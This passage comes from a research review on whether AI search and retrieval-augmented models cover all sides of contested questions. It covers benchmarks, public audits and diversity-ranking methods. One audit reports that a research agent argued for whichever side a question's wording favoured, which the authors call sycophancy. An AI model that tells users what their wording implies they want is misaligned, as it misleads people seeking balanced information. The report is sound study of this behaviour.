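| Llama3 8B | 3.55 | 4.01 | 3.99 | 3.42 | 2.58 |
| Qwen2 7B | 3.79 | 5.96 | 5.29 | 4.16 | 2.78 |
| Phi-3 mini | 4.82 | 7.01 | 6.86 | 4.71 | 3.40 |

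Retrieval helped the two commercial models and hurt the three small open ones. The benefit of plain retrieval for GPT-4o mini was tiny and may not be real. In another test of plain retrieval in the same paper, the model scored 3.77 instead of 3.94, a difference twice as large as the supposed benefit.

The comprehensive prompt told the models that the question was debatable and asked them to cover various perspectives. It improved every model by between 0.84 and 1.78 points, compared with at most 0.98 from retrieval. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 3.91 to 2.13, which means that its typical probability for a token of a reference answer rose from about one in four to nearly one in two. A longer prompt that also asked for evidence and a balanced introduction brought further gains, mainly for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reached 2.35.

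### Whether the perplexity measure rewards length

Asking for a comprehensive answer also tends to produce a longer one, and the measure strongly favors long answers. Across the 12 models that Xu and colleagues compared without retrieval, average answer length and score had a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 would mean that models with longer answers always scored better. GPT-4o averaged 434 tokens and scored 3.07 (lower is better). Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 199 tokens and scored 4.63, worse than several much smaller models that wrote more.

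Xu and colleagues asked models for answers of a set length. Longer answers scored better, and GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shrank when all three wrote the same amount. They conclude that GPT-4o's advantage comes partly from its tendency to write longer answers.

A longer answer has room for more viewpoints, so the correlation between length and score doesn't prove that the measure is wrong. Annotators' rankings of answers from five models had a correlation of about 0.82 with the measure's rankings. But their instructions favored answers with many angles and detailed evidence, so the annotators probably preferred longer answers too. Scoring the same answers with irrelevant padding added would show whether length alone raises the score. Without that test, the improvement from the comprehensive prompt could be due to more viewpoints, more detail about the same ones, or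 both.

Length may also help explain why retrieval seemed to hurt the small models. If they copied a few points from the search results and stopped, their scores would have fallen even if the points were good. They could also have found viewpoints that the reference answers lack, which would not have raised their scores.

All five models scored 0.14 to 0.38 points higher when the system retrieved only from domains that Xu and colleagues considered trustworthy, such as .edu and .gov. The reference answers came from pages on the same domains, so the higher scores may reflect a closer match with those pages as well as better sources.

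Xu and colleagues came closer to counting viewpoints in an additional experiment, in which five models each answered 200 questions five times without retrieval. They counted a reference answer as covered if its embedding was close enough to that of at least one of the five responses. The models covered 62–72% of the reference answers, so they apparently missed about a third of the viewpoints even with five attempts. Some of the matches may be false, because opposing viewpoints can have similar embeddings.

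Depending on the model, 72% to 95% of answers at least acknowledged that people disagree, according to one automatic judge. The smallest model, Qwen2 0.5B, did so 79% of the time, but its answers averaged only 72 tokens, which leaves little room to explain three or four viewpoints.

### When the retrieved documents disagree

Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, ran an early experiment on dropped arguments, using a very simple task. They took arguments from ProCon, a website that lists the pros and cons of public controversies, and gave a Google language model one to three for each side. The model, which they had already adapted to the task with 80 examples, had to write a neutral answer that included all of these arguments and no others.

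At a setting that makes the wording fairly random, 20% of the answers had an error, counting both dropped and invented arguments, so at least 80% contained everything they should have. The researchers also trained a second model to detect dropped arguments. Given one answer that had clearly dropped an argument and one without errors, it would identify the faulty one about 90% of the time.

Real search results are harder because nobody has extracted the arguments or labeled the sides. Cattan and colleagues collected 458 questions with an average of 9.2 Google results each. Some of the questions came from ConflictingQA, a dataset Wan, Wallace and Klein built in 2024 to study which web pages a language model's answer agrees with when the pages conflict. Two annotators read each question's results and classified any conflict among them, and a third reviewed the classification.

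On 115 questions, the results contained conflicting opinions or research findings. Examples include whether fasting is good for people with diabetes and whether humans are fundamentally good or evil. A suitable answer had to reflect the debate explicitly and summarize the viewpoints neutrally. When the documents instead gave compatible parts of an answer, the model had to combine them without presenting them as a debate, and when they agreed, it had to answer directly. A language model judged the answers, and its decisions matched human ones in 89 of 100 cases.

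The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning before it answered, responded appropriately with each of four prompts. The plain prompt gave it only the question and the search results. In the two-step version, it first classified the conflict, then answered given that classification. In the one-step version, it did both at once. In the last version, the researchers told it the correct category.

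| What the search results contained | Plain prompt | Two steps | One step | Told the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 36.2% | 73.3% | 69.8% | 87.9% |
| Compatible parts of an answer | 83.3% | 83.3% | 78.1% | 94.7% |
| Outdated or false information | 74.2% | 75.8% | 78.8% | 80.3% |
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 71.0% | 90.1% |

With a plain prompt, the model did far worse on conflicting opinions than on anything else, and other models showed similar trends. The retriever did not cause this, because annotators had confirmed that the retrieved results contained the conflict. Prompt length is also an unlikely cause. Each result was an excerpt of at most 512 tokens, so the prompts came to about 5,000 tokens, which is short for a model of this generation. The long-context problems of the older models in PerSphere therefore don't explain this failure, and improving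 how models read long prompts might not fix it.

Cattan and colleagues found two kinds of failure when they examined unsuitable answers to these questions. Some answers gave a single viewpoint. For example, an answer about the origin of the hot dog covered only the Chicago-style version, although according to the sources both Frankfurt and Vienna claim to have invented the sausage. Other answers gave several viewpoints but strongly favored one. Such an answer could cover every viewpoint and still count as a failure, so the 36.2% is not the share of answers with full coverage.

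Such failures are easy to overlook because the sentences are usually accurate. With the plain prompt, the search results supported 96% of this model's factual sentences across all categories. An answer that supports only one side would pass a check that compares each sentence with its source.

Having the model look for a conflict roughly doubled its success on contested questions. There were only 115 of these questions, so the difference between the one-step and two-step versions could be due to chance, but the improvement over the plain prompt is much too large for that. On questions where the sources agreed, however, the share of suitable answers fell by 4 to 7 percentage points. The usual mistake there was to express unnecessary uncertainty or mention alternative answers, a mild form of the false balance that critics of pluralism worry about.

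Agrawal and colleagues object that this benchmark focuses on resolving conflicts instead of preserving diverse views. The objection holds for the questions with outdated or false sources, where the model has to choose the correct answer. It hardly applies to the 115 questions with conflicting opinions, where the model fails if it chooses a side.

A model may include a viewpoint in its answer but represent it inaccurately. *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) compared 11 models on opinionated political texts. Recent models such as GPT-4o did well overall, but all 11 struggled to write summaries faithful to the intended perspective. Checking only whether each viewpoint is present would not detect this problem.

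The balance of the documents also affects which side the answer takes. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, built a collection of documents for 210 contested questions, then added factually correct documents that supported only one side. On average, the additions made up 18.9% of a topic's ProCon documents. If a topic started with 40 documents for each side, 19 additions would shift the balance from 50–50 to about 60–40.

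Adding documents that favored one side was enough to shift the answers of all four models tested, each from a different company, toward that side. The shift grew as the researchers added more documents. A separate model classified each answer as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1), and the researchers averaged these scores over all the questions. The average measures which way the answers lean but not whether they mention the other side, because a supporting answer counts as +1 whether it presents the opposing arguments at length or leaves them out.

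## What audits of public AI search systems find

Researchers audit public AI search systems by submitting questions and examining the answers and their links. They test chatbots with web search, AI summaries such as Google's AI Overviews, and research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Unlike in a laboratory experiment, the researchers can't choose which documents the system retrieves.

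### Whether answers to debate questions give both sides

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) directly scored whether answers contained both sides of a debate. They asked nine systems 168 debate questions from ProCon and reported results as of 27 August 2025. GPT-5 split each answer into statements and labeled each one as agreeing with the slant of the question, disagreeing with it or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement on each side.

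An answer could therefore pass with a single opposing sentence, but most failed. The table gives the results for five research agents and for GPT-5 with ordinary web search. The averages in the last two columns appear to include another 135 questions on specialist subjects.

| System | One-sided answers | Sources listed per answer | Statements per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 18.3 | 141.6 |
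| You.com deep research | 63.1% | 57.2 | 52.7 |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 7.7 | 30.1 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 69.7% | 13.5 | 34.9 |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 33.2 | 23.9 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 3.6 | 36.7 |

The other three systems were the ordinary search modes of You.com, Bing and Perplexity. Their rates ranged from about 50% to just over 83%, and Perplexity's was the highest.

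All these rates would probably have been lower if the questions had been neutral. One question was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", which asks for the arguments on one side. Such wording may have biased the search as well as the answer, as it did in the experiments on query wording. When the researchers asked GPT-5 deep research why we should ban bottled water, it argued for a ban, and when they asked why we should not, it argued against one. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this sycophancy and warn of echo chambers, but some people who ask such a question want exactly those arguments, for instance to prepare for a debate.

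The scoring also has weaknesses. The researchers report no comparison between GPT-5's judgments and human ones for the labels that decide one-sidedness, though they made that comparison for two other tasks, rating an answer's confidence and checking statements against sources. An answer made up entirely of neutral statements also counts as one-sided. Four of the six rates in the table don't match any whole number of answers out of 168, which suggests some answers were missing from the count.

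The highest rates may partly reflect how little of the text addressed the question. GPT-5 judged only 12–13% of the statements from Gemini and Copilot relevant, or about three to five per answer, which left few chances to cover both sides. But GPT-5 deep research averaged about 124 relevant statements, and more than half of its answers to debate questions still had nothing on one side, so a lack of relevant statements can't explain its result.

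Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) used more neutral wording in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*. On 7 and 8 December 2025, they submitted 1,000 debate questions, such as "Should LGBT rights be protected by law?", to Google Search and to the Gemini 2.5 Flash model with search turned on. Of Google's AI Overviews, 33.4% opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. Both took sides on questions such as whether to include robots in the military and whether to restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming.

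These figures describe only how an answer begins, not whether it goes on to present the opposing case. The two Google products run on similar lightweight Gemini models, so the gap between them suggests that how a company sets up its product strongly affects whether the answer takes a side.

In May 2026, the research company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. That failure rate is much higher than in the tests above, but the results can't be compared because Forum AI's test was broader, and a balanced answer with one wrong date could fail it.

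### How many pages the systems read and cite

Auditors can usually count the pages that a system lists or cites, which may differ from the number it retrieved or read. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) counted links for 4,706 queries in September 2025, covering politics, science, shopping and everyday matters. The next table shows its averages alongside those from the two audits above.

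| System | Date | Pages per answer | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, deciding for itself whether to search | September 2025 | under 1 | Kirsten and colleagues |
| GPT-4o Search, which always searches | September 2025 | 4 | Kirsten and colleagues |
| Google AI Overviews | September 2025 | 9 | Kirsten and colleagues |
| Google AI Overviews | December 2025 | 9.2 | Grossman and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | December 2025 | 9.7 | Grossman and colleagues |
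| Perplexity Sonar | September 2025 | 14 | Kirsten and colleagues |
| Search modes of You.com, Bing and Perplexity | August 2025 | 3.4–4.0 | Narayanan Venkit and colleagues |
| GPT-5 with web search | August 2025 | 13.5 | Narayanan Venkit and colleagues |
| Five research agents | August 2025 | 3.6–57.2 | Narayanan Venkit and colleagues |

*Answer Bubbles* (2026) reports slightly lower numbers, with a median of three sources for a search version of GPT and an average of seven for AI Overviews. Most ordinary answers are therefore based on between three and 14 pages, and a research agent may list several dozen.

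The number of links also depends on the question. Kirsten and colleagues found that a tenth of queries got an AI Overview with fewer than one link on average, while another tenth got 17 or more. Overviews with two links or fewer mostly answered short factual queries, and the 2% with more than 30 tended to answer open-ended ones, such as "What jobs will AI agents replace?" Contested questions may therefore get more links than the averages suggest. An AI Overview shows only three of its sources unless the reader clicks for more.

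Web pages are much longer than the passages in the retrieval benchmarks. In the Google corpora of BERDS, a page had about 60 passages of 100 words each. The often-quoted average of 17.8 passages is therefore less than a third of a page, and nine pages would contain about 540. Almost every system in the table has more than enough text, judged by amount alone.

But the passages of one page usually support the same view, so it may be better to treat each page, rather than each passage, as one draw in the earlier two-sided model. The table below shows the results for four page counts, assuming each page supports at most one side and the system picks pages at random.

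| Pages | Chance of both sides if each has 27.5% of pages | Chance of both sides if they have 50% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 11% |
| 9 | 89% | 37% |
| 18 | 99% | 60% |
| 57 | almost 100% | 95% |

Nine pages would usually be enough to cover an evenly divided dispute, but far too few for a lopsided one. Coverage is easier in practice because real pages, such as encyclopedia entries and news reports, often describe both sides, but harder because real rankings favor pages that resemble one another. The page count also doesn't show how much of each page the model received, since a system may pass on only a few excerpts.

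### Many sources, few viewpoints

The number of sources an answer lists is a poor guide to the number of viewpoints it covers, because several sources can make the same argument and one source can present several. In the DeepTRACE audit, the You.com agent listed more than seven times as many sources as Perplexity's, yet both gave one-sided answers to 63.1% of the debate questions. You.com's answers cited only about a third of the sources they listed.

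Different systems also draw on very different pages. Grossman and colleagues measured the overlap between two systems' lists by dividing the number of shared pages by the total number of distinct pages across the two lists. For debate questions, the overlap was 0.24 between AI Overviews and the ordinary Google results, and 0.10 between AI Overviews and Gemini. With nine or ten pages in each list, that is three or four shared pages for the first pair and fewer than two for the second.

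Some of the difference comes from publishers' decisions. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and the *New York Times*. All 21 block the software Google uses to collect material for Gemini's answers. If an argument appears mainly in those outlets, Gemini can't retrieve it from their own pages.

Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, also examined the searches that the models wrote. Every day from 17 October to 3 November 2026, they asked five models the same simple question about each of the 35 US Senate races. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, or about five per model for each race and day. Two models answering the same question on the same day usually shared less than 10% of their sources.

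The models also searched for different things. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini seldom searched for polls and focused on the candidates' positions. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and nearly a fifth were to the candidates' campaign sites, while more than half of Claude's were to news. If a retriever receives only queries about polls, it will probably return little about policy, however many pages it fetches.

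Miyazaki and Thompson classified sources rather than viewpoints, so their results don't establish that Claude's answers left out the candidates' positions or that GPT's were more balanced. A news report about a poll may also describe the candidates' positions. A model that cites campaign sites gives each candidate's case in the candidate's own words only if it cites both candidates' sites.

In an audit published in *Politico* on 25 September 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites that look like local newspapers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives the figures. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer told the reader that a cited site was partisan. The rates ranged from 29.2% for Grok (seven answers)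 to 70.8% for ChatGPT (17 answers), but each chatbot gave only 24 answers.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. These add up to 48.2%, the share of answers that cited either kind, so no answer cited sites from both sides. This may be because each prompt dealt with a subject that only one side's sites had covered. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period. A retriever that treated all these sites alike would therefore still have returned more left-leaning pages.

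Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes NewsGuard analysts as writing that voters were receiving partisan talking points "in the guise of neutral news summaries". The analysts' counts support a narrower claim because they measure citations, and a chatbot can cite a partisan site for a candidate's age or present the site's argument alongside the opponent's. NewsGuard also sells a browser extension that labels sources in chatbot answers, so it benefits when people worry about those sources.

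One publisher can appear in a large share of a chatbot's answers on a topic. *The Washington Post* found that the Ballot Brief, a website one man built with AI to influence what chatbots tell voters, appeared in 22% of ChatGPT's answers about the election and 75% of Copilot's (quoted in Werdmuller, 2026, *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*). Systems differ in how well they keep such sites out of their answers. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's answers picked up websites of unknown origin aimed at key House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

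Ordinary search results aren't necessarily better than AI answers. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots failed less often than search engines on false stories from abroad. A search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. The AI answers linked to state-controlled and state-aligned media at about the same rate as the search engines did.

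### The range of claims in answers and in search results

Counting distinct claims comes closer to counting viewpoints than counting websites does. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, did this for 27 language models, including GPT-5, from four families. The 155 topics included nuclear weapons, free speech and the Berlin Wall. For each topic, the models responded to 200 differently worded requests, such as a request for an essay. Software broke the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning.

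The researchers measured diversity with a formula that ecologists use for species:

diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. If two claims each make up half of the total, the diversity is 2. If one makes up 90% and the other 10%, the diversity falls to 1.4 because the second claim seldom appears. A model therefore scores higher when it makes many different claims and doesn't mostly repeat a few of them.

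For comparison, the researchers collected up to 40 Google results per topic on 1 January 2026. These pages had an average diversity score of 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the best model, so the search results were at least 18.7% more diverse. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026) reports that chatbots were 18.7% less diverse, but by the same scores GPT-5 was 15.7% less diverse.

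Retrieval closed part of the gap. In a statistical model of all the results, answers from memory scored about 940 and answers with retrieval scored about 1,600, which is 70% higher. The gain was larger for countries whose topics had more varied search results (correlation 0.73), which fits the benchmark evidence that coverage depends heavily on the corpus. Small models gave more varied claims than large ones.

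Wright and colleagues built their own retrieval system, which gave each model up to 1,000 tokens of text from the top 20 search results. Their figures therefore don't describe the search functions of ChatGPT or any other public product. They also don't describe what one person sees, since few people read 200 answers or 40 web pages on a topic.

More claims may not mean more viewpoints. A hundred separate facts about how East Germany built the Berlin Wall would raise the score without adding a viewpoint. A hundred arguments for free speech and none against would score higher than one argument on each side.

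In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited Reddit Answers, which searches the discussion site Reddit and summarizes what its users wrote. They asked it 10,000 questions, three times each, based on real posts from 20 communities about money, health, law and family life. A typical answer drew on about seven communities, and answers drew on at least 11 discussion threads on average.

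The system was more likely to retrieve popular posts. Goyal and colleagues based each question on an existing post, so they knew of at least one relevant post for each. In the larger communities, a post with ten times the score of another (a count based on users' votes) had 64% higher odds of being retrieved. Within threads, the system strongly favored comments that were already prominent. An answer could therefore combine seven communities and still present mainly the majority opinion in each, though the researchers did not count viewpoints. The system was also less likely to select personal experience than formal advice, and its summaries used far fewer first-person phrases than the comments they drew on.

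### Hidden documents and changing products

Auditors rarely see the documents that a system retrieved but didn't use. If an answer about bottled water omits the case against a ban, the retriever may have missed it or the model may have dropped it. Lists of uncited links and records of the model's searches help a little, but neither shows all the text that the model received.

Asking the same question repeatedly gives some indirect evidence. Goyal and colleagues found that, for questions from large communities, Reddit Answers retrieved exactly the same posts in 41.8% of pairs of runs. The two answers were nearly identical in 89.6% of those pairs, but in only one pair in 8,657 when the posts differed. Almost all the variation between runs therefore came from retrieval.

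This result does not show that retrieval caused most omissions, because a model that always drops the same viewpoint would also give nearly identical answers to identical documents. The experiment explains why two users may read different answers, but not why both answers may omit the same viewpoint.

Other systems are also unstable. Kirsten and colleagues asked questions that called for "yes", "no" or "neither", and found that up to 27% of the responses changed within five minutes. Two sets of AI Overview results collected two months apart shared only 18% of their pages, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. One answer is therefore weak evidence of how a system treats a topic, though an audit with many questions can still give a fair average for its date.

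The average can also go out of date. In the *Post*'s first round of tests, Claude mostly used established voter guides from nonprofits, but by the second round it often linked to the Ballot Brief. NewsGuard warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that repeating one of its audits weeks or months later will probably produce different outputs. The DeepTRACE rates are from August 2025, and companies have since released new models, so current products may do better or worse.

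Auditors may also test a slightly different product from the one people use. Grossman and colleagues used a developer interface for Gemini, without the instructions that Google may add in its public app, so the 5.6% of answers that opened with yes or no may not match what app users see. For AI Overviews, they used an automated service and found that its sources were as similar to those from a signed-in browser as the sources from two automated runs were to each other. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues avoided the problem by collecting answers from the public websites, because the developer interfaces did not supply all the text, citations and links they needed.

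## Trials of methods meant to raise coverage

Retrieving more passages is the simplest way to find missing viewpoints, but it lengthens the prompt. Researchers have therefore tried to fit more viewpoints into the same number of passages by reordering the search results or by changing the query, the retriever or the index.

### Maximal marginal relevance

The standard way to reorder results is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which dates from 1998. It fills the list one passage at a time, and at each step it adds the passage with the highest value of

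λ × (similarity to the question) − (1 − λ) × (similarity to the closest passage already in the list)

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. A value of 1 reproduces the original ranking, and lower values penalize repetition more heavily. In the next table, λ is 0.5 and three passages must be chosen from four invented ones on whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good.

| Passage | Viewpoint | Similarity to the question | Similarity to A | Score with A in the list |
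|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Pupils who let ChatGPT write their essays lose more than anyone gains | More harm | 0.90 | – | – |
| B. The same argument in slightly different words | More harm | 0.88 | 0.95 | −0.035 |
| C. The fraud it makes easy costs more than the tool is worth | More harm | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| D. Free tutoring for millions outweighs the mistakes | More good | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

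MMR picks A first because the list is still empty, so only similarity to the question counts. D then scores highest, at 0.5 × 0.76 − 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.13. If the similarity between C and D is 0.40, C keeps its score of 0.10 and comes third. MMR therefore returns A, D and C, which cover both sides, while the original ranking would have returned three passages on harm.

Now suppose that D argued, in nearly the same words as A, that pupils who let ChatGPT help with their essays gain more than anyone loses. D would still support the other side, but with a similarity to A of 0.90, its score would fall to −0.07, and MMR would return A, C and B. The penalty depends on how close two embeddings are, regardless of whether the passages agree. Agrawal and colleagues object to MMR because opposing opinions on a topic often share a vocabulary, so the method discourages a system from retrieving both.

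### Query expansion

Query expansion changes what the system searches for but not the ranking formula. In the version Chen and Choi tried, GPT-4 writes several answers to the question from different perspectives, each about 44 words long, without access to the reference list. The retriever searches once with each answer instead of the question. The software then takes the top passage from each set of results, then the second from each, and so on, skipping duplicates, until it has k passages.

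This approach relies on retrievers' tendency to return text that agrees with the query. It works only if GPT-4 writes at least one query for each side, but its instructions were to give distinct perspectives, with no mention of sides. For the question of whether more choice makes people unhappy and stressed, the first three perspectives were all arguments for "yes", about decision paralysis, overload and regret.

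### Both methods on BERDS

Chen and Choi tested the two methods on the contested questions in BERDS. MMR chose its five passages from the retriever's top 100. The table gives the share of questions with full coverage, and the last column is for the same retriever with ten passages and neither method.

| Corpus and retriever | No method, k = 5 | MMR, k = 5 | Query expansion, k = 5 | No method, k = 10 |
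|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, BM25 | 8.2% | 8.0% | 10.4% | 13.9% |
| Wikipedia, Contriever | 14.4% | 15.5% | 14.8% | 23.7% |
| Sphere, BM25 | 24.7% | 25.4% | 26.2% | 38.1% |
| Sphere, Contriever | 30.6% | 33.6% | 33.7% | 45.7% |
| Google results, BM25 | 21.6% | 21.2% | 25.0% | 34.7% |
| Google results, Contriever | 26.4% | 26.6% | 24.8% | 41.5% |

MMR's largest gain was 2.9 percentage points, with Contriever on Sphere. This was only a small part of the possible gain, since Contriever's top 100 passages covered 83.1% of those questions by the judge's count, which is probably too high.

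The values chosen for λ also suggest that repetition was not the main problem. Chen and Choi tried five values between 0.5 and 0.99 for each of eight combinations of retriever and corpus, two of which used DPR. In seven of the eight they chose 0.95 or 0.99, which gives the penalty for repetition very little weight. They did not try 1, so they could not switch MMR off where it did harm.

Query expansion raised coverage more often, in six of the eight combinations. BM25 gained on all three corpora, perhaps because the generated answers supplied words that the question lacked. With Contriever on the Google results, however, coverage fell from 26.4% to 24.8% even though precision rose from 50.5% to 52.6%. The extra queries could not bring in new pages, because each Google corpus contains only those that Google returned for the original question, but this can't fully explain the drop, since BM25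 gained 3.4 points on the same pages. DPR did badly on Sphere with either method, and query expansion cut its coverage from 3.9% to 2.0%.

In every row of the table, retrieving five more passages raised coverage more than either MMR or query expansion did. For Contriever on Sphere, each passage from the sixth to the tenth raised coverage by 3 points on average, so each method helped about as much as one extra 100-word passage.

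### Choosing the passages as a set

MMR never reconsiders a passage once it is in the list. Lu and Sidiropoulos (2026), in *Principled and Scalable Diversity-Aware Retrieval via Cardinality-Constrained Binary Quadratic Programming*, instead give a score to the whole set of k passages:

θ × (k − 1) × (sum of the similarities to the question) − (1 − θ) × (sum of the similarities between passages, counting each pair twice)

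The constant θ serves the same purpose as λ. With θ = 0.5 and three passages, the score is the sum of the passages' similarities to the question minus the sum of the similarities within the three pairs. In the ChatGPT example, A, C and D score 2.46 − 1.50 = 0.96. If B is as similar to C as A is, A, B and C score 2.58 − 2.15 = 0.43, so the best set again covers both sides. But if D is worded like A, with a similarity of 0.90 to A and B and 0.60 to C, the score of A, C and D drops to 0.36, and A, B and C, the three passages on harm, now score highest. Judging the set as a whole therefore still penalizes opposed texts with similar wording.

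A pool of two million passages contains too many possible sets of 25 to compare them all, so the algorithm lets passages be partly selected at first and repeatedly shifts weight toward the k passages that would improve the score most. Lu and Sidiropoulos prove that, under a mild assumption about the embeddings, every local maximum of this relaxed problem selects only whole passages.

The tests used factual questions with several answers. For QAMPARI, whose questions ask for lists, Llama-3.1-8B wrote answers from the selected passages. The next table gives the F1 score of those answers, which falls when items are missing or wrong. For each diversity method, it shows the best result from four settings of the method's constant.

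| F1 of the answers on QAMPARI | k = 25 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking | 18.2 | 18.5 |
| MMR | 18.6 | 18.3 |
| Set selection | 19.1 | 18.7 |

Gains this small could partly come from picking the best of four settings. With θ = 0.6 and 25 passages, too much diversity lowered F1 to 16.4, because varied but useless passages displaced ones that contained answers. Lu and Sidiropoulos point out that Wikipedia contains less repetition than most collections, which leaves little for a diversity method to correct.

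When the number of passages was doubled from 25 to 50 with the ordinary ranking, the answers contained 24.2% of the correct items, up from 21.3%, but precision fell from 22.0% to 20.3%.

### Several embeddings for one question

A single question embedding can't be close to passages whose embeddings lie far apart. Chen and colleagues therefore built AMER, a retriever that produces several embeddings for each question. A language model reads the question and outputs the embeddings one at a time, using each as input for the next. The system searches with each embedding separately and takes passages from each set of results in turn.

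The correct passages have no natural order, so training such a model to match its first embedding to a particular passage would teach it an arbitrary sequence. Chen and colleagues instead wait until the model has produced all its embeddings, pair them with the correct passages in whichever way gives the smallest total error, and train the model to reduce that error.

On artificial data, AMER always found all five targets, while a single embedding seldom did. The gains on real text were much smaller. The table shows the relative change in full coverage from a single-embedding retriever to AMER, for two sets of factual questions. Questions in AmbigQA are ambiguous and have 2.6 target passages on average, and those in QAMPARI have 6.1. The "scattered" columns are for the third of questions in each set whose target passages have the least similar embeddings.

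| Relative change in full coverage | AmbigQA, all | AmbigQA, scattered | QAMPARI, all | QAMPARI, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMR | +0.1% | +0.5% | −1.8% | 0.0% |
| Generated keywords added to the question | +3.0% | +4.8% | −8.6% | +1.0% |
| Several embeddings | +4.2% | +5.0% | +21.4% | +144.7% |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks, since a rise from 2% to 5% of questions would be a relative gain of 150%. But the method helped most where the answers were far apart, which supports the idea behind it.

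Chen and colleagues did not test AMER on contested questions. It would probably help more when the sides argue in different terms than when they use the same words. Training is also an obstacle because it requires questions with known passages for each viewpoint, and BERDS lists the viewpoints but does not mark which passages in the corpus support them.

### Searching for each viewpoint in turn

Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026), in *DIVERGE*, had a language model look for viewpoints that its earlier answers had missed. Their system first answers the question as an ordinary RAG system would, from five passages found on the open web. The model summarizes the viewpoints in that answer, proposes one that is missing and writes a search query for it. The system searches again and reranks the results with an extended form of MMR, which also penalizes passages that resemble those from earlier rounds.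 The model uses the new passages to write another answer, framed by the new viewpoint, and revises it so that it still addresses the question. The system repeats these steps until it has ten answers.

The trial used 100 prompts from IssueBench, a dataset about political issues, and 100 from Infinity-Chat, a set of mostly everyday requests. A language model extracted the main claims from each group of ten answers. The table gives the share of claims in the IssueBench answers that were distinct. A claim counted as distinct if its embedding was not too similar to those of claims already counted.

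| Method | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 45.6% | 42.7% | 48.0% | 29.0% |
| Ordinary RAG | 39.4% | 40.3% | 34.4% | 30.0% |
| RAG with MMR | 41.8% | 42.9% | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| RAG with several queries | 41.5% | 39.5% | 33.2% | 29.0% |
| DIVERGE | 84.9% | 75.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% |

MMR raised the share by at most 2.6 points over ordinary RAG, and searching with several rewritten queries lowered it for three of the four models. Hu and colleagues conclude that more varied passages do not by themselves produce more varied answers. DIVERGE at least roughly doubled the share, with little change in quality as rated by a language model.

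The comparison in the table is uneven. Both methods used five passages per answer, but DIVERGE ran a new search for each answer and could use up to 50 different passages across its ten answers. Ordinary RAG searched with the same question ten times and was not instructed to avoid repeating itself. The trial also did not include a step to merge DIVERGE's answers, so a reader who wants every viewpoint would need to read all ten.

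Distinct claims are also not the same as viewpoints. Ten different arguments for one side would get a perfect score. A claim and its negation might also count as one because their wording is similar. Some of the IssueBench prompts request only one side, such as a positive review of the LGBTQ+ movement's effects on society. The trial is relevant to contested questions, but it doesn't show how often every side appears. In a separate check of 50 queries, two annotators found at least four distinct and meaningful viewpoints for each one. Hu and colleagues also examined 30 of the system's low-quality answers, and 40% had drifted partly away from what the user wanted.

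A simpler method produced similar diversity without any retrieval. It asks the model, in a single prompt, for ten candidate answers and their probabilities. With GPT-5.1, 77.3% of the claims were distinct, slightly more than with DIVERGE, and quality was 4.80 out of 5, compared with 4.85 for DIVERGE. The weaker models lost more quality. Qwen3, for example, scored 3.32, compared with 4.45 with DIVERGE. The simpler method also gives readers no retrieved sources to check.

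### Training for coverage of sub-questions

Most retrievers learn from pairs of a question and one relevant passage, so their training does not reward choosing documents that cover several aspects. Ju, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Search for Coverage*, trained a retriever called CoveR with a different signal. They started with about 90,000 research-type queries that people had typed into Bing and GPT-4 had split into sub-questions. For the query "Why are gas prices spiking?", one sub-question was about supply and demand and another about taxes.

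Llama-3.3-70B rated how well each of about 20 candidate documents answered each sub-question, which took 24 million judgments. A document's coverage score is the share of sub-questions it answers well. The retriever learned to rank documents with high coverage scores above those with low ones. A second training signal moved the score for the main query toward the average of the scores for its sub-questions.

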